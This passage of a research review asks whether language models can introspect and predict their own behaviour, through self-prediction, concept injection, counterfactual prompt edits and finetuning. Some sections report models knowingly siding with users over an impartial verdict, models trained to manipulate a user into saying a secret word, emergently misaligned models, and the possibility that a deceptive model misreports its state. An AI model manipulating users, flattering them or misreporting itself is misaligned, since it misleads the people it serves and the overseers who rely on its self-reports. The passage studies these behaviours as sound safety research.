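In other items, the model had to predict whether it would continue a number sequence with an even number, or whether it would choose B or D on a multiple-choice science question. Some items were closer to what a developer might want to know, such as whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking reply to "Should we charge customers for software updates?"

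The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. The tests used a new kind of prompt but covered properties the model had learned to predict in training. For instance, a model might learn to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia passages, then be tested on predicting the second character of its continuations of lists of animals.

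Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common value of each property. Training raised accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Some of this gain could come from learning the format of the task or picking up general patterns in the answers. The second model had the chance to learn these too:

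| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of another model trained on the same record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3% | 0.8 points lower |

Finetuning a model to predict itself changes its answers slightly. The second model therefore trained on the finetuned model's answers, so that both models were learning to predict the same target.

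### From better prediction to privileged access

To conclude from these results that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, one needs four premises:

1. The model predicts its own answers better than the other model does.
2. Both models had the same evidence about those answers.
3. The other model could make equally good use of that evidence.
4. The model had not already learned the relevant facts about itself in earlier training.

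If all four hold, the extra accuracy must come from something inside the first model that the second one lacks.

The accuracies clearly support the claim of better self-prediction for three of the four models. GPT-3.5's advantage is statistically significant but tiny.

The two models trained on the same number and mix of examples. The second model didn't have the first one's entire training data, and Binder and colleagues assume that examples of the first model's behaviour are a good enough substitute. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

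The models' calibration also suggests that they drew on more than the record. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about such percentages. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between the two sets of probabilities. On second characters in the animal task, the gap for Llama fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it trained on itself. When GPT-4o and Llama trained on each other's records, the corresponding gap fell only to 21.3. For Llama, the effect was smaller on other properties.

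The models are unlikely to have relied on facts they had learned about themselves earlier, because they predicted themselves poorly before the training. Binder and colleagues also tested this explanation by changing a model's behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary questions, with no hypothetical questions among them. The finetuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the training set. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. For questions about the ethical stance of its answer, the figures were 76% and 24%. A model relying on stored facts about its former behaviour should have matched the old answers more often than the new ones. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

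Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this is indirect evidence of privileged access. An outsider who saw the 1,000 examples could have predicted some of the changes by guessing that GPT-4o would now answer more like Claude. The experiment is stronger evidence that GPT-4o wasn't relying on memorised self-descriptions than that no observer could have done as well.

The premise most open to doubt is that the second model could use the evidence as well as the first. A difference in general capability can't explain the gap, since GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own answers better than the other model did. The wording of the questions might have contributed, because the second model was trained on questions about what "you" would answer, although the answers were another model's. Binder and colleagues later replaced "you" with "another model" in the training prompts for GPT-4o, but its accuracy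 at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%.

But a capable model may still be bad at imitating a particular other model, because it has to learn from examples when to depart from its own tendencies. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, made this point with an analogy. If you split a dataset in two and fit both a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models will probably agree with each other more than with either logistic one, but this doesn't mean that linear regression introspects. A model might likewise have an advantage in predicting itself only because no other model is as similar to it.

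### A comparison with near-identical models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without training them further. Some pairs of models were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random starting parameters. Others were a base model and its assistant version, two members of the same family, or two unrelated models.

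In the first experiment they used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ as strings of text:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" It is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

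If model $A$ has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should correlate better with those probabilities than with those of another model $B$, even a nearly identical one. Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between $\Delta\text{Meta}_A$ and $\Delta\text{Direct}_B$ for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They used the 294 sentence pairs that produced enough disagreement to be informative.

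The models' answers and their probabilities both identified grammatical sentences well, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a version with a different random start, or those of its base or assistant counterpart. Correlations were higher between more similar models, but after Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, a model's correlation with itself was about 0.05 lower than expected from its correlations with less closely related models.

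In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two have no right answers, so a model's answers and probabilities couldn't agree simply because both were correct. Self-prediction again showed no advantage in any of the four sets, or when only the larger models were considered.

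These results don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. The two studies also used different kinds of questions. "Is the following sentence acceptable in English?" is a question about English, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence should still answer that it is unacceptable. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the model would fail if asked about its own output. Song and colleagues note that larger, closed models might do better.

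Their criticism of the comparison in *Looking Inward* is stronger than their null result. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides which of them produced the answers. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two more similar models, self-prediction had a small advantage for one model and none for the other, as one would expect if much of the larger gap in *Looking Inward* came from differences between its models. A better test would finetune two nearly identical models on one model's answers. If both predicted that model equally well, its predictions about itself would still contain information that GPT-4o lacked, but a similar model would have that information too.

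### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues speculate that a trained model predicts its own answers by self-simulation. A language model produces each token in a single forward pass, in which its layers process the input one after another. Suppose someone asks the model for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers might compute the likely continuation, "Fuji", and the later layers might extract the "u". Self-simulation would explain the good calibration, because the model would be simulating the whole range of answers it might give. The researchers did not look for these steps inside a model.

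A commenter in the forum discussion argued that this mechanism would involve no introspection. Finetuning might have taught the model to read "If you were asked this question, what would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer to this question?" The task would then require only two-step reasoning, as when a model names the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The first model would do better because it would only have to answer a slightly reworded question the same way.

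One reply was that models without the training show no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, which is surprising if the hypothetical is just a rewording. The commenter could accept this, because on their view the finetuning teaches the model to treat the hypothetical as a rewording. Another reply conceded that the words "if you were asked" might not matter. Any capable model can learn who Bill Clinton's mother was, but the second model could not work out the first model's answers even with thousands of examples.

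Binder also argued that self-simulation is a legitimate way to learn about oneself. People can discover something about their values by imagining whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. A model that works out what it would say about charging subscription fees, and recognises that answer as wealth-seeking, has likewise learned something about itself. It learns nothing particular to itself by working out what it would name as the capital of France, because other models would give the same answer.

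This seems right about privileged access. A prediction can be informative about a particular model even if the model gets it by answering the question internally, without any general picture of its own character. The commenter suggested that a model with such a picture should be able to use its dislike of violence to predict that it would review a violent film negatively, without simulating the review. A reply pointed out that another model with the same observations might also infer that dislike, so knowledge of one's traits may not be privileged.

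Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't reliably predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also failed to detect when their answers would be biased towards an opinion. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, which a model that must answer immediately can't fit into one. Even short answers are difficult when the model has to extract a property from them. Binder reports that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well but had trouble with this second step. The accuracies of around 50% therefore reflect the difficulty of two-step reasoning as well as any lack of information.

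The training also carried over poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Models improved on one task that resembled the training questions, but did not consistently improve on other tests of self-knowledge or at coordinating with copies of themselves.

Binder thinks the finetuning drew out an ability the models already had, because more examples didn't improve their predictions. Another commenter replied that a prompt that worked without training would be better evidence of this. Researchers have since also used reinforcement learning to train self-prediction, but using another training method can't show whether the models had the ability beforehand.

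For an outsider who wants to know what a model will do, these limits matter more than whether the process counts as introspection. Anyone who can ask a model how it would respond to a short prompt can usually just give it the prompt. Self-prediction would be most useful where running the model is expensive or dangerous, as in long tasks with real consequences, but the method failed on even moderately long outputs. A single simulated answer also doesn't show how often a model behaves in a certain way across many situations.

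### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. Privileged access means that a model's report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

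They compare this with a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values stored in memory, whereas a "reflective" program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values. Every language model uses its internal states in the ordinary way, including when it classifies film reviews by sentiment, but nobody takes that ability as evidence that the model introspects.

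Accurate reports alone can't establish second-order computation. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If tampering usually makes them larger, the rule would detect it reliably without representing anything about the model's processing. Better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers.

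Singh and colleagues judge that the self-prediction experiments meet the condition of privileged access but not that of second-order computation, because to simulate itself a model need only produce an ordinary answer and then reason about it. They acknowledge that the second condition reflects one family of philosophical views. On another view, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, which is much closer to self-simulation.

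Whether a model has privileged access depends on what the observer can do. In separate work that Singh and colleagues describe, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. The self-prediction experiments would probably fail that test if the third party could query the model, because asking the original question and reading the second letter of the answer takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction. They would be more likely to pass if the observer had only the record.

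A model can forecast its own behaviour without second-order computation. If its simulated answer matches the real one, an observer can use it whether or not the model represents its own states. Second-order computation matters more for claims that a model can monitor its processing or notice when someone has interfered with it.

### Classifiers that see only the input

Singh and colleagues re-examined two other experiments and found that neither establishes even privileged access. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations as it read descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They used the probe's output to sort the descriptions into two groups, showed the model examples labelled by group, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

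The model could also have done well by recognising which actions were unethical. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that the groups still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the text. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group. In another version, they based the groups on the main direction in which the activations varied. On this version, a classifier that saw only the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them in context, matched or beat the model when given a similar number of examples.

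The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), concerned conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt asserts. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it represented each answer, and asked the model to predict which of three levels the measurement fell into. Models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifier saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and was right 50% to 57% of the time. The classifier had some advantage, because it learned from about 450 examples and the models from 30. Still, the comparison shows that much of the information was available without looking inside the model.

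These results don't show that models lack access to their activations, and Singh and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A model might be able to report some internal states but not the arbitrary ones a probe picks out after shuffling. The objection doesn't directly apply to *Looking Inward*, where the second model had the input and a record of the first model's behaviour and still did worse.

### Injected concepts and the gaslight control

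Concept injection avoids the problem of clues in the input, because the researcher changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, added a direction representing a concept to the activations of Claude models. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether this had happened. The models detected some of the injections and rarely reported one when there was none.

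Singh and colleagues accept that this meets the condition of privileged access. But every injected trial was also unusual, so the models may have detected only that something was odd. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers added a "gaslight" condition, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up. This may put the model in an unusual state without anyone altering its activations.

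When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 11% of the trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of the gaslight trials. This result is hard to interpret alone, because a model that noticed the strange prompt had no accurate way to say so. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

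| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When the researchers injected a concept, Llama usually detected that something had happened, but it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as an injection. It answered "injection" more often after a real injection than after the gaslight prompt, so its answers may contain some information about the source. Detection rates varied widely between concepts, and Llama performed near chance with another wording of the instructions.

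Telling the two kinds of interference apart would not prove second-order computation either, since a model might detect a characteristic trace of each without monitoring its own states. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, which outsiders cannot access. That model may distinguish injected concepts from suggestive prompts better than the open models did.

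## Models asked how a changed prompt would change their answer

Suppose a bank uses a language model to recommend whether to approve loans, and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's race affects the recommendation. The auditor can delete the applicant's race, run the model again and compare the answers. This works only for details the auditor thinks to test, and a loan file contains many. A model that could accurately report what influences its decisions could reveal a bias before anyone tested for it. Researchers test for this ability with counterfactual questions, which ask a model whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. They then make the change and check whether the model's prediction was right.

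### Deciding without knowing race or gender

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. They wrote each one for men and women of four racial groups, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each decision, with no race or gender and with "they" as the pronoun. The model's answer to that version is what it decides when it really doesn't know. They measured every answer by its log-odds,

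$$\ell = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

With race and gender in the prompt, $\ell$ differed from its blinded value by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a blinded model gave "yes" a 50% probability, a shift of 1.34 towards "yes" would raise that to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models the full prompt with various instructions. In one, they asked what the models would have decided "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person". If a model could predict its blinded decision, the difference would fall close to zero.

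| Instruction added to the full prompt | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from blinded answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The models' predictions of their blinded decisions were further from those decisions than their ordinary answers were. The instructions mostly reduced the gaps between demographic groups, so an auditor who looked only at those gaps would think they had helped. But they also changed the overall approval rate. When asked what they would have decided without the information, the models became much more likely to approve, especially in cases where the blinded model would have refused. They sometimes overcorrected for demographic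 gaps too. For one scholarship, GPT-4.1 had favoured men by 0.67 on the log-odds scale, but it disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked this question.

A large change in log-odds doesn't always change the decision, because a model that was nearly certain of "yes" can still answer "yes" afterwards. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first.

### Nine kinds of question

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, let models reason before answering and asked about many more kinds of change. They define self-modelling as agreement between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does, whether the information comes from inside the model, from the prompt or from general knowledge of language models. Their benchmark has nine question types:

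| Question to the model | How the researchers find the true answer |
|---|---|
| Would this edit change your answer? | Compare the most common answers before and after the edit |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Pair answers from the two prompts and count how many pairs differ |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | Try all three |
| Which of three parts of the prompt matters most? | Remove each part in turn |
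| Can you write an edit that would change your answer? | Run the model on its own edit |
| What will you output? | Compare with the real output |
| How often will your output have a certain feature? | Count, for example, how often the code contains a loop |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Measure accuracy |
| How confident did you say you were? | Look up the earlier statement |

The prompts come from four existing test sets, covering school mathematics, programming, harmful requests and social stereotypes. The edits include false hints, formatting rules and a note that nobody will review the answer.

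A model can get a high score by always making the same prediction. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, always predicting no change will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore report skill, which is the model's score minus the score of the best constant guess. That guess depends on how often each outcome occurs for that model, but not on the particular prompt.

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. General capability didn't determine the ranking, since the small Qwen3-8B had a higher skill (0.108) than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (0.056). These values should be judged against a maximum below the nominal 1. When constant guessing scores 0.95, for example, a perfect predictor has a skill of only 0.05.

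In another respect, the average overstates skill. For the two question types with free-text answers, predicting one's own output and writing an edit, the benchmark sets the constant guess's score at zero, so any partial success counts as skill. Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.489 on predicting its output and 0.572 on writing an edit. Its average on the other seven types, calculated from the published scores, was −0.013.

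### Predicting the sensible answer

In one of the mathematics problems, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs two pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. Asked beforehand, all three models predicted they would ignore the note and still answer 623.

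This prediction was correct for Claude Opus 4.7, whose most common answer stayed the same, and wrong for the other two. All three models gave the same reason for it, that the note contradicts the problem, even though they behaved differently. The contradiction is a good guide to how one ought to answer, but it is weak evidence of how a particular model will answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes elsewhere. One prompt told it to give a smaller number than it had calculated. It predicted that this instruction influenced its answer most, but it had ignored the instruction every time. Its answer depended instead on the request for hours, without which it usually answered in minutes. When asked which of three additions was most likely to make it refuse a question about steroids, it chose a warning to assume the worst of the user. That warning produced no refusals in five attempts, while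 a demand for a particular data format produced one.

In both cases the model seems to have judged an instruction by how strongly it was worded. Zeng and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. They are still notable because the models were told to think about their own tendencies, not the correct answer. A model with room to reason could also have worked through both versions of the prompt and compared the results, but in the weight problem the models reasoned about which answer was right.

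### Training on the model's own reversals

Zeng and colleagues next tried to train this ability. They collected prompts from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 then proposed edits to each prompt. Some were meant to look harmless but change the target model's answer, and others to look important but leave it unchanged. The target model answered both versions of the prompt several times. When an edit didn't have the intended effect, Claude Opus 4.5 received the result and tried again. Each target model needed its own data, because an edit that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

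The training used reinforcement learning. The target model wrote 16 answers to each question, and an answer earned 0.5 for following the required format plus up to 1 for accuracy. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Average skill rose in all three model families. The table also includes the average for the seven question types that have a real baseline, again calculated from the published scores:

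| Skill before → after training on all question types | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | −0.007 → 0.092 | 0.108 → 0.120 | 0.080 → 0.127 |
| Seven types with a real baseline | −0.104 → 0.000 | −0.013 → −0.002 | −0.027 → −0.001 |
| "Would this edit change your answer?" | −0.107 → −0.003 | −0.068 → −0.089 | 0.082 → −0.027 |

Training improved the models on the seven types, but only to the level of always making the same guess. An auditor would most want to know whether an edit would change the answer. None of the trained models predicted this better than always giving the more common reply would, and training made GPT-OSS-20B worse at it.

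Much of the gain also came from answering in the right format, because the benchmark gives unreadable answers the lowest score. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the raw-score improvement for Qwen3-8B, which improved least, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B.

A model with zero skill may still discriminate well between edits that would change its answer and edits that wouldn't, and only be poorly calibrated. There is some evidence of this from Llama, which ranked edits in held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.70 after training only on the likelihood that an edit would change its answer. An auditor could use such a ranking to decide which edits to try first.

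Training on one question type often helped with others. For Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, every run that trained on a single type raised the average over all nine types, while for Qwen3-8B four of the eleven runs lowered it. Some of this transfer must again come from formatting, because GPT-OSS-20B had often reached its length limit before giving an answer, and learning to finish helps with any question. Ordinary finetuning on example answers transferred badly, with Llama producing gibberish on question types outside its training.

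A harder version of the training used conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers changed something early in a conversation, and the model had to predict how strongly a judge would rate its later display of a behaviour such as self-preservation. Training on these conversations alone improved Llama and GPT-OSS-20B on the single-turn benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse.

### Whether the gains come from privileged access

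Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer. They then tested whether the models were using information about themselves by repeating Binder and colleagues' comparison, in which one model predicts another's behaviour. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. With a different pair, each model did better on itself. Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.129 on its own behaviour, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-20B had 0.125 on its own, against 0.085 for Qwen3-8B.

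Zeng and colleagues conclude that the predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whose behaviour it predicts, and that the gains don't consistently show privileged access. Their caution seems right, though neither result settles the question. Llama may have some privileged access and still predict its own behaviour less accurately than a stronger model does. The advantage in the second pair may be due only to how dissimilar the two models are, as in *Looking Inward*.

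Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reach the opposite conclusion using models they did not train for the task. They asked models to predict a particular word of their answer to a creative-writing prompt, without reasoning first. Across ten models, accuracy ranged from 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) to 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B). How impressive this is depends on which word they had to predict, since a model can predict its first word just by starting to answer. The paper's main text gives a range from the first word to the tenth, but its appendix gives only the first three.

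In the other relevant task, models predicted their conclusions before reasoning towards them. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. Each model reasoned through each dilemma ten times and gave probabilities for the two options. Separately, it predicted those probabilities without reasoning. The ten models scored between 54.1% (Hermes 4 405B) and 70.3% (Llama 3.3 70B).

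If reasoning rarely changes a model's opinion, the model might predict its reasoned answer well just by giving its immediate opinion. Naphade and colleagues therefore also asked for the immediate opinion. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate opinions to the probabilities it gave after reasoning, which suggests that it can anticipate some of the effect of reasoning. But it might also have learned that reflection generally makes people less certain about hard dilemmas, and moved its probabilities towards the middle. That would improve the match without any knowledge specific to GPT-5.2.

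Their evidence for privileged access is that, across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This comparison is again between dissimilar models, so it has the same weakness. The questions also differ from those of Zeng and colleagues. Self-simulation may be enough to predict a word of the answer. To predict the effect of an edit, a model also has to work out two answers and compare them. To predict a blinded decision, it has to exclude information already in its prompt.

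### Letting the model look

Christian and Mazor gave each of their two models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which has no access to the original conversation. A model can use the copy to find out what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's race, which a person who already knows the race can't do.

The models didn't use the tool reliably. When asked what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 8%. They almost never used it when told not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its calls to the tool, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% of them. Qwen2.5-7B left gendered pronouns in 65% of its calls.

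Christian and Mazor then wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the models the copy's answer. Both models mostly adopted it. Their decisions moved closer to the blinded ones than under any other instructions, and no longer significantly favoured any group. So the models could use the copy's answer when given it, but could not produce it by imagining that they lacked the information.

The method worked less well against sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor took 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and switched which side was the user's without changing either account. The switch moved the log-odds of the models' verdicts by 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Seeing the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's greatly reduced this bias but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the copy's verdicts that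 favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 94% and 89%.

Christian and Mazor interpret this difference as knowing sycophancy, because the models had the impartial verdict and sometimes overrode it. The overrides show that missing information wasn't the only cause of the bias. But they may not have been intentional, since the user's framing was still in the prompt and could have influenced the final answer in the same way as before.

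For a single short prompt, running the changed version is again better than asking the model to predict its answer. But someone still has to choose what to remove from the prompt, and the model's predictions might help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour. Before the auditor planned its attack, the target model answered three questions about its own weaknesses. These answers helped the auditor draw out slightly worse behaviour from Llama and Qwen, and they would also help an attacker.

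## How training on a behaviour changes self-description, and the reverse

Unlike editing a prompt, finetuning can change a model's behaviour in every conversation, which allows a different test of self-knowledge. Researchers train a model to behave in a new way without describing the behaviour, then ask the model about itself to see whether its self-description has changed too. Conversely, models trained on text about AI systems may come to behave as that text describes.

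### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *Tell me about yourself*. They finetuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, or writing code with security flaws. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could later describe it without seeing any examples in the prompt. In a third setting, a model learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which it gets an unsuspecting user to say a secret word.

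Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with open models from Google and Alibaba. They asked the gambling model whether it preferred risk or safety, the coding model whether its code was secure, and the game-playing model which word it wanted the user to say. They also tested how small a change to the model was enough. In the smallest version of the finetuning, they left a layer's weights $W$ alone and added a multiple of a single direction $b$ to its output:

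$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and the learned vector $a$ determines how much of $b$ to add. A further version added a fixed vector to the activations without finetuning the model's weights.

| Share of answers that described the trained behaviour | Finetuning in all layers | One direction in one layer | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
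| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

These percentages are hard to judge because Bozoukov and colleagues don't give scores for the untrained models. Their closest thing to a control was a test that used the vectors from one setting in another. With the vectors for risky choices, only 18% to 22% of answers to the coding questions described insecure code. The vectors for the two behaviours were also nearly unrelated, so the training doesn't seem to have activated a general ability to observe oneself.

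*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes that finetuning finds a vector that shifts the model towards a general representation, such as one of risk. This shift could make the model both choose gambles and call itself a risk-taker, even if it never examines its own choices. It might also make the model say that people or other AI systems prefer risk, so asking about them would help show whether the model's self-description is specific to itself.

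But behaviour and self-description don't always change together. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that different directions in a model's internal representations change its risk-taking and its self-reported attitude to risk. Much of the effect on behaviour came from task-specific tendencies, such as choosing larger quantities. A model could acquire that tendency without starting to describe itself as a risk-taker.

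### Models that call themselves harmful

Finetuning on a narrow fault can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models report this change. They finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to repair the models with correct answers or secure code.

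To measure harmfulness, each model was given 320 provocative prompts, and the worst of its ten responses to each was scored. The models were also asked whether they were, for example, harmless or harmful. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and were close to zero before the finetuning.

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
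| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, self-ratings of harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with harmful behaviour. This suggests that asking a model about itself could help a developer notice that finetuning has gone wrong. But it would be a poor way to check a repair, because the repaired trivia models rated themselves far less harmful than the models trained on insecure code did, even though they were slightly more harmful. The mismatch was worst in the two smaller model sizes, where self-ratings fell after the repair but much of the harmful behaviour remained.

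The models' apparent honesty may also have a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer questions wrongly might call itself harmful because that was the wrong answer before the training, in which case the answer would be true only by accident. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that finetuning may teach models to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection, and that a deceptive model could misreport its state.

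### Randomly assigned preferences

"Risky" and "harmful" are broad labels, and a model could apply them correctly by chance or as a side effect of its training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder by training models on preferences with random numerical weights. They invented 100 decision-makers with names such as Macbeth, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth might like small flats and dislike high ceilings, for instance. If $a_i$ is the normalised value of attribute $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the decision-maker chose the option with the higher total

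$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i$$

Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights assigned to that decision-maker. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each one and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

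In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices.

| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without finetuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
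| After further training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The near-zero correlations for the original models rule out common sense as the main explanation. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half.

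The further training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. When the models chose for new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These preferences weren't random, so a general sense of what such a character would want may have helped.

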